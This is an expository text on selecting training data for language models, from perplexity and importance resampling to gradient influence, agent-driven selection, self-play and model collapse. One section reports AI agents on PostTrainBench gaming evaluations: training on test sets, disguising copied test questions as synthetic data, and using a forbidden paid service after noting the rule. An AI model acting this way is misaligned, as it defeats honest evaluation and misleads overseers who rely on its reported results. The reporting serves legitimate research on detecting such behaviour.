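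The computing time depends on the classifier. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier built on a language model needs about 6,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) to process 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A simpler classifier based on word statistics needs under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors.

Another filter uses perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of n tokens it is

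PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Developers may keep only texts with mid-range perplexity, on the theory that models learn little from very predictable text and that very unpredictable text is often garbled. Others keep the texts with the highest perplexity. Measuring perplexity requires running a language model once over every document, which takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on them.

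Perplexity doesn't measure relevance, since a garbled page and an advanced radiology textbook can both be hard to predict. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million questions and instructions with answers. The average score was 41.1 for random examples drawn evenly from each source, 38.9 for examples with mid-range perplexity and 30.4 for those with the highest perplexity.

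### Resampling towards a target

A program can match the target's proportions by drawing documents at random with suitable probabilities, instead of taking the highest scores. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, call their version DSIR. It uses the same ratio as importance weighting, p_target(x)/p_pool(x), but estimates it from word counts because nobody can estimate the probability of whole documents reliably:

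1. List the single words and adjacent pairs of words in each document, and assign each to one of 10,000 buckets with a fixed formula.
2. Estimate the share of each bucket j in the target sample, p_j, and in the pool, q_j.
3. Give each document the weight w(x) = Π_j (p_j/q_j)^(z_j), where z_j is the number of its words and pairs in bucket j.
4. Draw documents without repeats, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

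In the example, the ideal weights would be 100 for lecture notes and 5 for news. Lecture notes would then make up 0.1% × 100 = 10% of the selection and news 10% × 5 = 50%, the same shares as in the good set.

DSIR needs little compute. It chose 100 million documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. Xie and colleagues used it to choose text for further training of RoBERTa, a small language model, and then tested the model on eight classification datasets. With the same amount of training for each method, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 83.8 for DSIR and 82.6 for randomly chosen text. Sources picked by experts gave 83.5 and the top documents from a quality classifier gave 83.7, so DSIR's advantage over those two is too small to mean much.

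The method depends heavily on the target sample. When Xie and colleagues tested each model on the dataset for which its training text was least suitable, F1 fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that word counts also bias the selection towards short documents. The logarithm of a document's weight is the sum of one term for each word or word pair, and these terms are negative on average for typical text in the pool. If they average −0.1, a document with 100 terms gets −10 and one with 1,000 gets −100, even if the two are equally relevant. Using the average term instead of the sum reduces the bias.

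### Gradient influence

LESS estimates how much training on an example would reduce the loss on the target. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is a list of how fast the loss on example z changes as each of the model's parameters changes. A simple training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size. The loss on a target example z′ therefore changes by approximately

−η ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (2, 1) and the learning rate η is 0.1. Training on a candidate with gradient (1, 0) lowers the target's loss by about 0.2, while training on one with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by about 0.1.

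Real models have billions of parameters, so LESS takes several shortcuts:

1. It trains a small correction to the model on a random 5% of the pool and saves a copy after each of four passes.
2. It computes the training step for every candidate at each copy and compresses it to 8,192 numbers.
3. It does the same with the gradients of the target examples, then scores each candidate by how closely the directions match. Each copy counts in proportion to its step size.
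4. The developer trains the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

LESS compares directions and ignores the size of the gradients because short answers tend to have larger ones, and would otherwise dominate the selection.

For a pool of about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 data-centre GPU. After that, choosing examples for another task took less than a minute. Xia and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. Training on the chosen 5% gave higher scores than training on a random 5% in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and higher scores than training on the whole pool in five of the nine.

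These comparisons leave out the compute needed to select the data. LESS also scores each candidate independently, so it can select many duplicates. It selects examples to reduce loss on the target task, but lower loss does not always lead to better answers.

### Fitting the mixture first

Examples can also be worth more together than apart. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, approximate the value of a selection S as

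u(S) ≈ Σ v_j + Σ φ_ij

where v_j is the value of example j alone and φ_ij is the extra value, positive or negative, of having both i and j. Suppose two examples each improve a score by 2 points. If together they improve it by 5, then φ is 1. If they are copies and together still improve it by 2, φ is −2. In a real pool of training examples, those from different domains, such as mathematics and code, often added to each other's value, while those from the same domain overlapped.

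Their method therefore decides how much to take from each domain before it picks any examples. It trains models on several mixtures, fits a regression that predicts a model's score from the amount of each domain, and chooses the mixture with the best predicted score. Within each domain, it then takes the examples ranked highest by a rule such as LESS. The earlier methods DoReMi and RegMix use small proxy models to set the domain proportions for a larger model.

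Zhang and colleagues report that their method achieved 20% to 54% higher utility than eight others, including LESS. Utility means improvement over the original model, so the percentage difference in final scores is smaller. If another method raised a score from 50 to 55, a gain 20% to 54% larger would raise it to between 56 and 57.7.

Trial runs take most of the extra computing, and more domains require more runs. The method typically fails when the best mixture for a short run or a small model isn't the best for the final one. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that easier data helps more when computing is limited, and harder or more varied data helps more when there is more of it. A small trial could therefore favour text that is too easy. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) checked whether a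 dataset's advantage lasts as computing increases by training 53 models per dataset over a thousandfold range of computing budgets, which few developers can afford.

### SIFT and the problem of duplicates

Fitting a mixture prevents one domain from crowding out the others, but duplicates can still fill a domain's share of the selection. They are a particular problem for nearest-neighbour search, which selects the candidates whose embeddings are most similar to a prompt's. Each candidate is scored only against the prompt, so if the closest text appears 50 times in the pool, all 50 copies get the top score.

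*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about Michael Jordan's age and number of children. Nearest-neighbour search returns one sentence with his age and another with his date of birth. Their method, SIFT, returns his age and the number of his children.

SIFT chooses data for test-time training, so it makes a new selection for every prompt. Like EPIG, it picks whatever most reduces uncertainty about the target. It measures that uncertainty with a simplified model in which the right answer is a linear function of the embedding. For a prompt x\* and a set of selected texts,

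σ²(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

k(a, b) is the similarity of two embeddings, found by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. The vector k holds the similarity between the prompt and each selected text, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the selected texts. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The noise term λ represents how unreliable a single text is as evidence. The first part is the uncertainty before any texts are selected, which is 1 if every embedding has length 1. The second part is how much the selected texts reduce that uncertainty, and its inverse matrix discounts texts that resemble one another. At each step, SIFT adds the text that makes σ² smallest.

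Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the prompt is (0.8, 0.6) and λ is 0.1. The pool contains two identical texts at (1, 0) and a third at (0, 1). The similarity to the prompt is 0.8 for each of the identical texts and 0.6 for the third. For the first pick, the uncertainty would become

- with a text at (1, 0): 1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.418
- with the text at (0, 1): 1 − 0.6²/1.1 = 0.673

SIFT therefore takes one of the identical texts, as nearest-neighbour search would. For the second pick, the matrix K + λI has 1.1 on its diagonal. Its other entries are 1 if the second text is the duplicate and 0 if it is the third text. The uncertainty would become

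- with the duplicate: 1 − 2 × 0.8²/2.1 = 0.390
- with the text at (0, 1): 1 − (0.8² + 0.6²)/1.1 = 0.091

Nearest-neighbour search selects the duplicate because 0.8 is more than 0.6, while SIFT selects the third text, which provides information about the half of the prompt that the first text did not cover.

The duplicate still has some value, as a second reading from a noisy instrument does. Choosing it third would lower the uncertainty from 0.091 to 0.063. SIFT can also choose the same text twice, but repeating the one at (0, 1) would lower the uncertainty only to 0.075. Confirmation matters more when there is more noise, and if λ were above about 2.6, SIFT would choose the duplicate second.

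If the pool held only copies of (1, 0), the uncertainty could never fall below 0.36, however many copies SIFT chose. Hübotter and colleagues call such remaining uncertainty irreducible. As in Young's example, it is irreducible only for that pool, and adding a single text at (0, 1) would let SIFT remove most of it.

They tested SIFT on the Pile, with 210 million training texts as the pool. For each test text, the program shortlisted the 200 nearest neighbours, chose 50 of them and trained the model for one step on each. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte, so a lower figure means better prediction. The table gives results for GPT-2, a small older language model, as a percentage of its bits per byte before this training.

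| Test text | Uncertainty sampling | Nearest neighbours | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.2% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Grant applications | 93.1% | 84.9% | 53.8% |
| US patents | 85.6% | 80.3% | 62.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 45.6% | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| General web pages | 92.6% | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Legal texts | 63.9% | 64.1% | 64.0% |

Training 50 times on the single closest text raised the overall figure to 133.3%, so a pool full of copies could make the model worse than no training would. SIFT's advantage was large for grant applications, patents and code, but small or absent for many other kinds of text. The figure for grant applications is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.9 points. Results with two larger models were similar, and SIFT did at least as well as nearest neighbours for every λ tested between 0.00000001 and 10.

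Choosing from 1,000 candidates with SIFT took less than 5% longer than nearest-neighbour search alone. The 50 training steps for every prompt add more time than the selection does. SIFT's uncertainty estimate had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's error, and the researchers used it to stop training early when more seemed unlikely to help. The test texts came from the same sources as the pool, so the results don't show how well SIFT would work on a task that the pool covers poorly. They also measure how well a model predicts text, not how often its answers are right.

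### When selection beats random choice

A fair test gives random choice the computing that selection would have used. Suppose a developer scores the whole pool with a model of size M, then trains a model of size N once on a fraction f of it. Relative to training on the whole pool, the total cost is about

f + c·M/N

where c is 1/3 for perplexity and 1 for a gradient, since a training step costs about three times as much as reading the text. If the developer selects 5% by gradients and the two models are the same size, the total is 105%, and it would be cheaper to train on everything. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size, the total is 15%. The selected 5% should then compete with a random 15%, whereas many papers compare it with a random 5%.

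Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained over 600 models to compare methods in this way. Choosing data with LESS took 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly twice as many as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole pool. For models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, low-compute methods that matched words or embeddings generally made the best use of computing. Selecting by perplexity or gradients became worthwhile when a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data for a 70-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model alone, LESS was worthwhile only when its gradients were reused for about 20 tasks.

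Ivison and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with a much larger pool. Their best method, RDS+, compares examples using the internal representations of the model to be trained. By their per-token estimates, scoring 5.8 million examples takes about as much computing as training on 970,000 of them, however many the developer then selects. With total computing held equal, RDS+ began to beat random choice when it selected about 326,000 examples. From there up to millions of examples, it was about two points better on average and used less computing. With 326,000 examples, most of the other methods did worse than random choice even before counting the computing used for scoring. Four of seven methods also got worse when the pool grew, as BALD did, perhaps for the same reason.

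Selecting training data can save a lot of computing time overall. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a 1.1-billion-parameter model further training on 1 billion selected tokens. The model did better than when it was trained on 10 billion unselected tokens, and the process took 69 GPU-hours, including selection, compared with 271. This result comes from one small model in one setting.

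Selection can help more when the target is narrow. If 1% of a pool is relevant, 10,000 random examples include about 100 relevant ones, and a perfect selection rule could increase that number a hundredfold. If half the pool is relevant, a perfect rule could only double it. Ivison and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Training on 10,000 examples that RDS+ selected from the full pool gave a score of 33.9 on school mathematics problems, compared with 16.5 for balanced random selection. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the scores were 47.5 and 45.3.

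Selection also has more room to improve results when the pool contains many poor examples. On web text, *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) beat random choice by an average of 3.1 points on 15 benchmarks with a 1-billion-parameter model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) started from 62,562 worked examples of reasoning and kept the quarter with the best structure. The model scored 69.5 with that quarter, the same as with all the examples, and 69.0 with a random quarter. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points, but most examples in the pool were apparently good enough already.

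The third favourable case is a small training budget. Nayak and colleagues compared budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples. Using gradient features to pick the closest match for each target question in turn often did best at the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, random examples often matched or beat popular selection methods, and on some tasks even the best selection was no better than leaving the model untrained. The ranking of methods also changed with the pool of examples. In a second pool, representations that needed less compute matched or beat gradients.

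These budgets count only the examples used for training. When total computing is scarce, a small selection can be the worst case, because the developer still has to score the whole pool. It makes sense if scoring takes very little computing, as with DSIR, or if many tasks can reuse the scores. It can also make sense if something other than computing, such as the price of licensed text, limits the number of examples. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) proposes choosing the amount of data and the data together, under a fixed limit on training steps. A developer who has already made a selection can still check it by training once more on a larger random subset, with the extra examples using as much computing as the scoring did.

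## Agents that find, select and generate training data

In the methods described so far, people write the selection rule and a program applies it. A language-model agent can write the rule itself, look for data online and write new examples when it finds too few. Each of these abilities widens the choice of data and makes the result harder to check.

### An agent that writes the selection rule

Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, gave agents a fixed pool of 553 million web documents. The task was to write a program that picks 14.4 million of them, about 2.6%, for training a language model. The program could use each document's length, the variety of its wording, its topic and format, and its perplexity under a small model. The search ran in a loop:

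1. The agent reads a summary of its earlier programs and their scores, then writes a new program.
2. The program selects its documents.
3. Four copies of a proxy model with 125 million parameters train on a sample of 880,000 of those documents. The copies differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Each run takes about ten minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU.
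4. The agent receives the score and returns to step 1.

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote 200 programs for each of two scores, 1,200 in all. One score was the proxy's loss, in bits per byte, on held-out documents from the same pool. The other was CORE, an average over 22 tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

The program with the best loss works as follows:

1. Fill a third of the selection with documents drawn at random.
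2. For each remaining place, draw three more documents at random.
3. Score the three. Varied wording raises the score, and so does low perplexity, though low perplexity counts for little if the wording is repetitive. An unusual length or an unusual number of characters per token lowers the score.
4. Subtract part of the average score for documents of the same topic and format, so that one favoured kind of page doesn't take over.
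5. Add random noise to each score and keep the document with the highest total.

With this kind of noise, a document with score sᵢ ranks first with probability exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ). A document that scores one point higher than two tied documents ranks first only 58% of the time. The program with the best CORE score fills half of the selection at random. For the other half, it draws twice as many documents as it needs and keeps the better ones, again with some noise. Neither program applies a strict cut-off like the one that removed the news in the earlier quality-classifier example.

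Meng and colleagues used these two programs to select data for models of five sizes, with three training runs for each. This table gives the loss, so lower is better:

| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| Quality classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |
| Mid-range perplexity | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
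| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| AutoData, tuned on loss | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, tuned on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |

The next one gives CORE, where higher is better:

| Selection method | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| Quality classifier | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.201 | 0.225 | 0.247 |
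| Mid-range perplexity | 0.093 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.228 | 0.254 |
| RegMix | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.232 | 0.257 |
| AutoData, tuned on loss | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.196 | 0.237 | 0.265 |
| AutoData, tuned on CORE | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.273 |

At each of the four smaller model sizes, one of the AutoData programs had the lowest loss, by a statistically significant margin. But the lead over random choice was at most 0.0015 bits per byte, or 0.2%, and neither program beat random choice at all four sizes. At 1.3 billion parameters, random choice had the lowest loss. AutoData had the best average CORE score at that size, 0.273 against 0.261 for random choice, but none of its gains on CORE were statistically significant.

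Random selection was a strong baseline in this test. NVIDIA had already filtered and balanced the pool, ClimbMix, and the held-out documents came from the same pool. A random selection therefore had the same mix as the held-out documents, and any program that changed the mix started at a disadvantage on loss. That may be why the agents' best programs kept so much of the selection random, and why the three older methods had a higher loss than random selection at every size.

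Luck could explain some of the gains found during the search. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.5 searched with different sets of document features, and its best programs beat random choice by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. If a search tries 200 programs that are all as good as random choice, the best will look about 2.7 standard deviations better by chance.

Each search also trained 800 proxy models, which took roughly three to five times as much computing as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once. The search would be worthwhile only if developers reused the program many times or on much larger models, and the results at 1.3 billion parameters give little reason to expect an advantage at larger sizes.

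### Requests in words

AutoData's agents needed a score to improve. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, built a system called DataMaster that starts from a request such as "Select medical question answering data". Four agents then work through a pool of questions with model answers:

1. The domain agent groups similar examples, labels each group after reading a few of them, and keeps the groups that fit the request.
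2. The characteristic agent inspects the data and writes filtering rules, such as length limits or forbidden keywords.
3. The informativeness agent decides how to weight four measures of what the target model could learn from an example. For factual questions it gives more weight to answers the model finds surprising, and for reasoning it gives them less.
4. The quality agent writes a marking scheme for the request, grades the remaining examples and keeps the best 10,000.

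Zhou and colleagues tested DataMaster with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and six pools of data covering mathematics, medicine and code. In all 18 combinations of model and pool, models trained on DataMaster's selections scored 3.5 to 9.9 points higher than models trained on 10,000 random examples. They also beat models trained on the whole pool in 12 of the 18, which is more convincing because the pools held 2 to 41 times as many examples as DataMaster selected. With the largest pool, 410,000 medical examples, two of the three models did better when trained on everything.

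Using a hosted language model cost about $4 per task, not counting the GPU time for the informativeness measures. One of these measures estimates how far a training step on an example would move the model's parameters, which should take about as much computing as training on that example.

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running here on Claude Opus 4.7, also generally beat the fixed selection methods. It beat DataMaster in 4 of the 18 combinations, despite instructions to limit costs. The benefit may therefore come more from having a capable model read the request and look at the data than from DataMaster's particular sequence of steps.

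DataMaster never trains a model to test its selection, so nothing corrects it if it misreads the request. For example, a hospital that asks for "radiology data" might want textbook knowledge or examples of terse reports. People could catch such a mistake by reading the filtering rules and the marking scheme before training starts.

### Agents that find their own data

Both systems chose from a pool that people supplied, but a system can also decide which data to collect. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of self-improving models, describe a web crawler that estimates, before fetching a page, how useful it will be for training. The crawler reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21% of the pages.

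*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Each agent received a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and had to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The agent had ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no training data or starter code. It could use any data except the benchmark's test questions. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks, in subjects from mathematics to health advice.

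In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write short programs within such a budget. The agent collected 203,178 examples and wrote a filter to remove any that contained the names of functions from the test. Training ran out of time after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which raised the share of problems the model solved from zero to 28.7%. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%.

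In March 2026 the best agent on PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained as assistants scored 51.1%. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best agent score of 27.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, charts later results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

Some of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models scored 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few solved examples. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% mostly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers.

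Agents did better than the developers on a few narrow tasks. The clearest example was function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly formed command for another program. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on one function-calling benchmark, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. This shows that an agent can specialise a small model, but it doesn't show that an agent could replace Google's team, because Google's version also has to hold conversations and do many other things.

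An agent that works through a series of scripts can find a good dataset but lose track of how much it helped. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) have the agent register every dataset it finds as an option, along with possible mixtures and training settings. The agent proposes several combinations of these. A statistical model fitted to the earlier trials predicts each one's score in every subject and picks the next one to try.

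The agents trained models for six benchmarks at once. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a base model of 1.7 billion parameters, the average score was 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best rival method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 53.8 and 40.8. The system came with working training code, while agents in the plain PostTrainBench set-up, one of the rival methods, had to write their own. Better choices of data may therefore explain only part of the difference.

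### How agents broke the rules on test data

Rank and colleagues had a language model act as a judge. It read each run's code, training scripts and data processing, looking for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. A run that broke the rules received the base model's score. Among the agents they added in a later round of tests, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. The violations were of four kinds:

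- An agent loaded the test set and trained on it. This was the most common kind.
- An agent copied test questions into examples that it described as synthetic, in one case after changing the names of the functions.
- An agent studied the model's mistakes on the test, or the marking criteria, and wrote training examples to match.
- An agent used a public dataset that already contained problems derived from the test.

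An agent could use a contaminated public dataset without knowing it. Studying a model's mistakes is normal practice when the questions come from a separate development set. Some of the other cases were clearly deliberate, and comments in the agents' code described the copying. Those comments made violations easier for the judge to detect, so it may have missed more of the violations that agents did not label. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations and raise false alarms.

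Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. Their evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. Some agents ran each task once while others ran it three times, so the raw flag counts are not comparable.

The 89% on function calling also needs some caution. The public copy of that benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rules on this benchmark with three of the four base models. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge passed, but the same agent produced it on the same benchmark, so a reader would want to see that run's training data.

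Agents can also break a rule they acknowledged earlier. Two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. After seven hours and several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. In a small preliminary experiment, *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed the explicit rules from the PostTrainBench instructions. One agent trained on the test set, and another inspected the test set and changed its training data to match. Explicit rules therefore seem to help, but withholding the test questions and access keys would be safer than relying on an agent to remember the rules.

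### Problems a system sets for itself

An agent can generate data when it can't find enough. Liu and colleagues' system checks which questions in a separate dataset the latest model gets wrong, then generates new examples to correct those weaknesses.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a single model to set and solve its own coding problems, with none supplied from outside. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the environment checks each proposed problem and supplies the correct solution before the model trains on that problem.

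The model earns a reward for setting useful problems as well as for solving them. If it solves a problem in a share r of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − r, or 0 if it never solves it. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem it solves in one attempt out of eight and 0 for one it solves every time. This selection rule resembles active learning because it favours problems the model can only just solve.

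A model can learn from problems it sets itself because running a program gives it information it did not have. Even an imperfect checker helps. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 93% of the accepted answers are right, and the model can train on those.

Keeping only solutions that pass a correctness check can also skew the training data toward easy problems. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Then 90% of the new examples will be easy. Rewarding hard problems, or setting a fixed number of examples for each difficulty level, counteracts this.

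How far a model can improve in this way is less clear. Training may teach it to solve new problems, or may only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve with many attempts. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites studies in which the gains from self-improvement reversed or reached limits.

No program can compute the correct reading of a chest X-ray, so a hospital would need a radiologist, a later diagnosis or another model to check readings. Using a model is risky because language models tend to favour their own output when they grade text. Such a model might throw out a radiologist's report and train on a worse one of its own. The hospital could test for this by having the model rank pairs of reports that radiologists had already ranked, without telling it who wrote them.

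### Repeated training on model output

Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when each new model trains on the previous one's output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), earlier work by Ilia Shumailov and others found that rare events disappear from the models' output and its range narrows.

Suppose 1 in 100 X-ray reports describes a rare disease, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it writes 100 new reports, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. If none does, a model trained only on those reports will never mention it, and neither will its successors.

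Errors build up in common cases too. Suppose a model only has to learn the average of some measurement, and its expected squared error after training on n real values is 1. Each later model also trains on n values, and the synthetic ones vary around the previous model's estimate as much as real values vary around the true average. The new model's estimate therefore carries over the old error and adds a new one. The next table gives the expected squared error when the real data is replaced, refreshed or kept.

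| Data in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 | 100 |
| 1% fresh real data | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| 10% fresh real data | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 50% fresh real data | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The original real data and all output so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the dataset grows by n values each round. Round k then adds only 1/k² to the error, so the total added never exceeds about 1.64.

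The example helps to explain why researchers seem to disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but adds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. In the example, 1% real data stops the error from growing forever, which fits the first paper, but the error levels off at about 50 times its starting value, which fits the second.

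Real models can do worse than the example. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that with 10% fresh data, the output of an image-generating diffusion model kept moving further from the true distribution as errors accumulated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the sources of error include limits on what the model can represent and imperfect training, as well as limited samples.

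*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that keeping the original data and adding to it is more robust than replacing it. It also lists other remedies, such as using a verifier to admit only good samples or correcting samples with expert rules before reusing them. Whether adding data prevents collapse depends on what the resulting model is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. After ten rounds in the example, the accumulated dataset has 10n values. The synthetic values did little harm but added no information about the measurement, so the error is 1.5, whereas it would be 0.1 if all 10n values were real.

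Even a very small share of synthetic data can matter in a large dataset. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that 0.1% can be enough to stop a model from improving further. Suppose, for example, that one value in a thousand comes from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. The overall average will then be off by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however many values there are. With 10,000 values, random error is ten times larger than this bias and hides it. Beyond about a million values, the bias is larger than the random error, and collecting more of the same mixture barely helps.

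The effect of synthetic data depends on how it was made and checked. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes findings that range from serious harm to a benefit when the data is used carefully. *SynthSentry* points out that the usual remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data or has labels for it. An agent that downloads text from the web often has none of these advantages.

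### Checking an agent's selection

If an agent found and selected data for the hospital's report-drafting model, five checks would help the hospital decide whether to trust the result.

1. **Compare with random choice on an equal budget.** The budget should include everything the agent spent, including failed trials. If the agent found its own sources, the hospital needs two baselines, one drawn at random from the data it already had and one drawn at random from what the agent found. The difference between the baselines shows the value of the new sources, and the agent's lead over the second shows the value of its selection rule.

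2. **Keep the final test sealed.** The agent can measure its progress on a development set, while people hold the test and run it once at the end. The agent in the published PostTrainBench run measured its models on up to 150 of the 164 problems in the programming benchmark. If an agent compares 20 models that each have a 50% chance of solving any of 164 problems, and their errors are independent, the best will appear about 7 points better than it is.

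3. **Log every source.** The log should record where each file came from, when the agent fetched it, which examples went into training and which model wrote any synthetic ones. The computer system that the agent runs on should keep this log, because an agent that disguises copied questions could also leave them out of its own notes. The log also lets the hospital keep real reports separate from generated ones in later rounds.

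4. **Search for contamination.** The search should cover reworded questions as well as exact copies, and it should include the public datasets from which the agent took its examples. It should also cover the base model. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports that test questions leaked into early training can stop affecting scores as training continues, then raise them again after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, even if the later data is clean. An agent could get credit for that rise. Newly written questions of the same kind can expose it after fine-tuning, which raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks. They are less useful after reinforcement learning, which also raised scores on similar benchmarks that had not leaked.

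5. **Repeat the work with different seeds.** The repeats should include the selection as well as the training, since an agent may choose different data each time. Three runs are often too few. If AutoData's lead of 0.012 on CORE at 1.3 billion parameters is real, and scores vary as much as they did in those runs, it would take about a dozen runs of each method to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

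## Choosing what to measure, ask, look up or try

A system can also gather data about the single case it is working on, for example by ordering a blood test, asking the patient a question or searching the web. Each of these takes time, money or effort, so the system has to judge whether the information is worth getting.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. Treating someone who doesn't have it causes a loss of 20, in some unit that combines money and harm, and failing to treat someone who does causes a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 from treating at once and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from sending the patient home, so without further information the doctor should treat.

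Now suppose there is a test that is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, the expected cost has two parts:

- needless treatment: 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4
- missed cases: 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3

The total is 4.4, so the test saves 14 − 4.4 = 9.6 and is worth doing if it costs less than that. Ronald Howard gave this quantity its standard treatment in *Information Value Theory* (1966). For an action a, an unknown state y and a test result t, the value of information is

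V = min_a E[L(a, y)] − E_t[min_a E[L(a, y) | t]]

The first term is the expected loss of the best action now. The second is the average loss if the doctor sees the result before choosing.

A test has value only if some result would change the decision. Here treatment is better whenever the probability of disease is above 1/6, or about 17%. A negative result from the 90% test lowers the probability from 30% to 4.5%, so the doctor sends the patient home. A negative result from a test that is right only 60% of the time would lower it to 22%, and the doctor would still treat. That test gives 0.02 bits of information about the disease but has no value for this decision. A test of this kind has to be right more than about 68% of the time to change what the doctor does.

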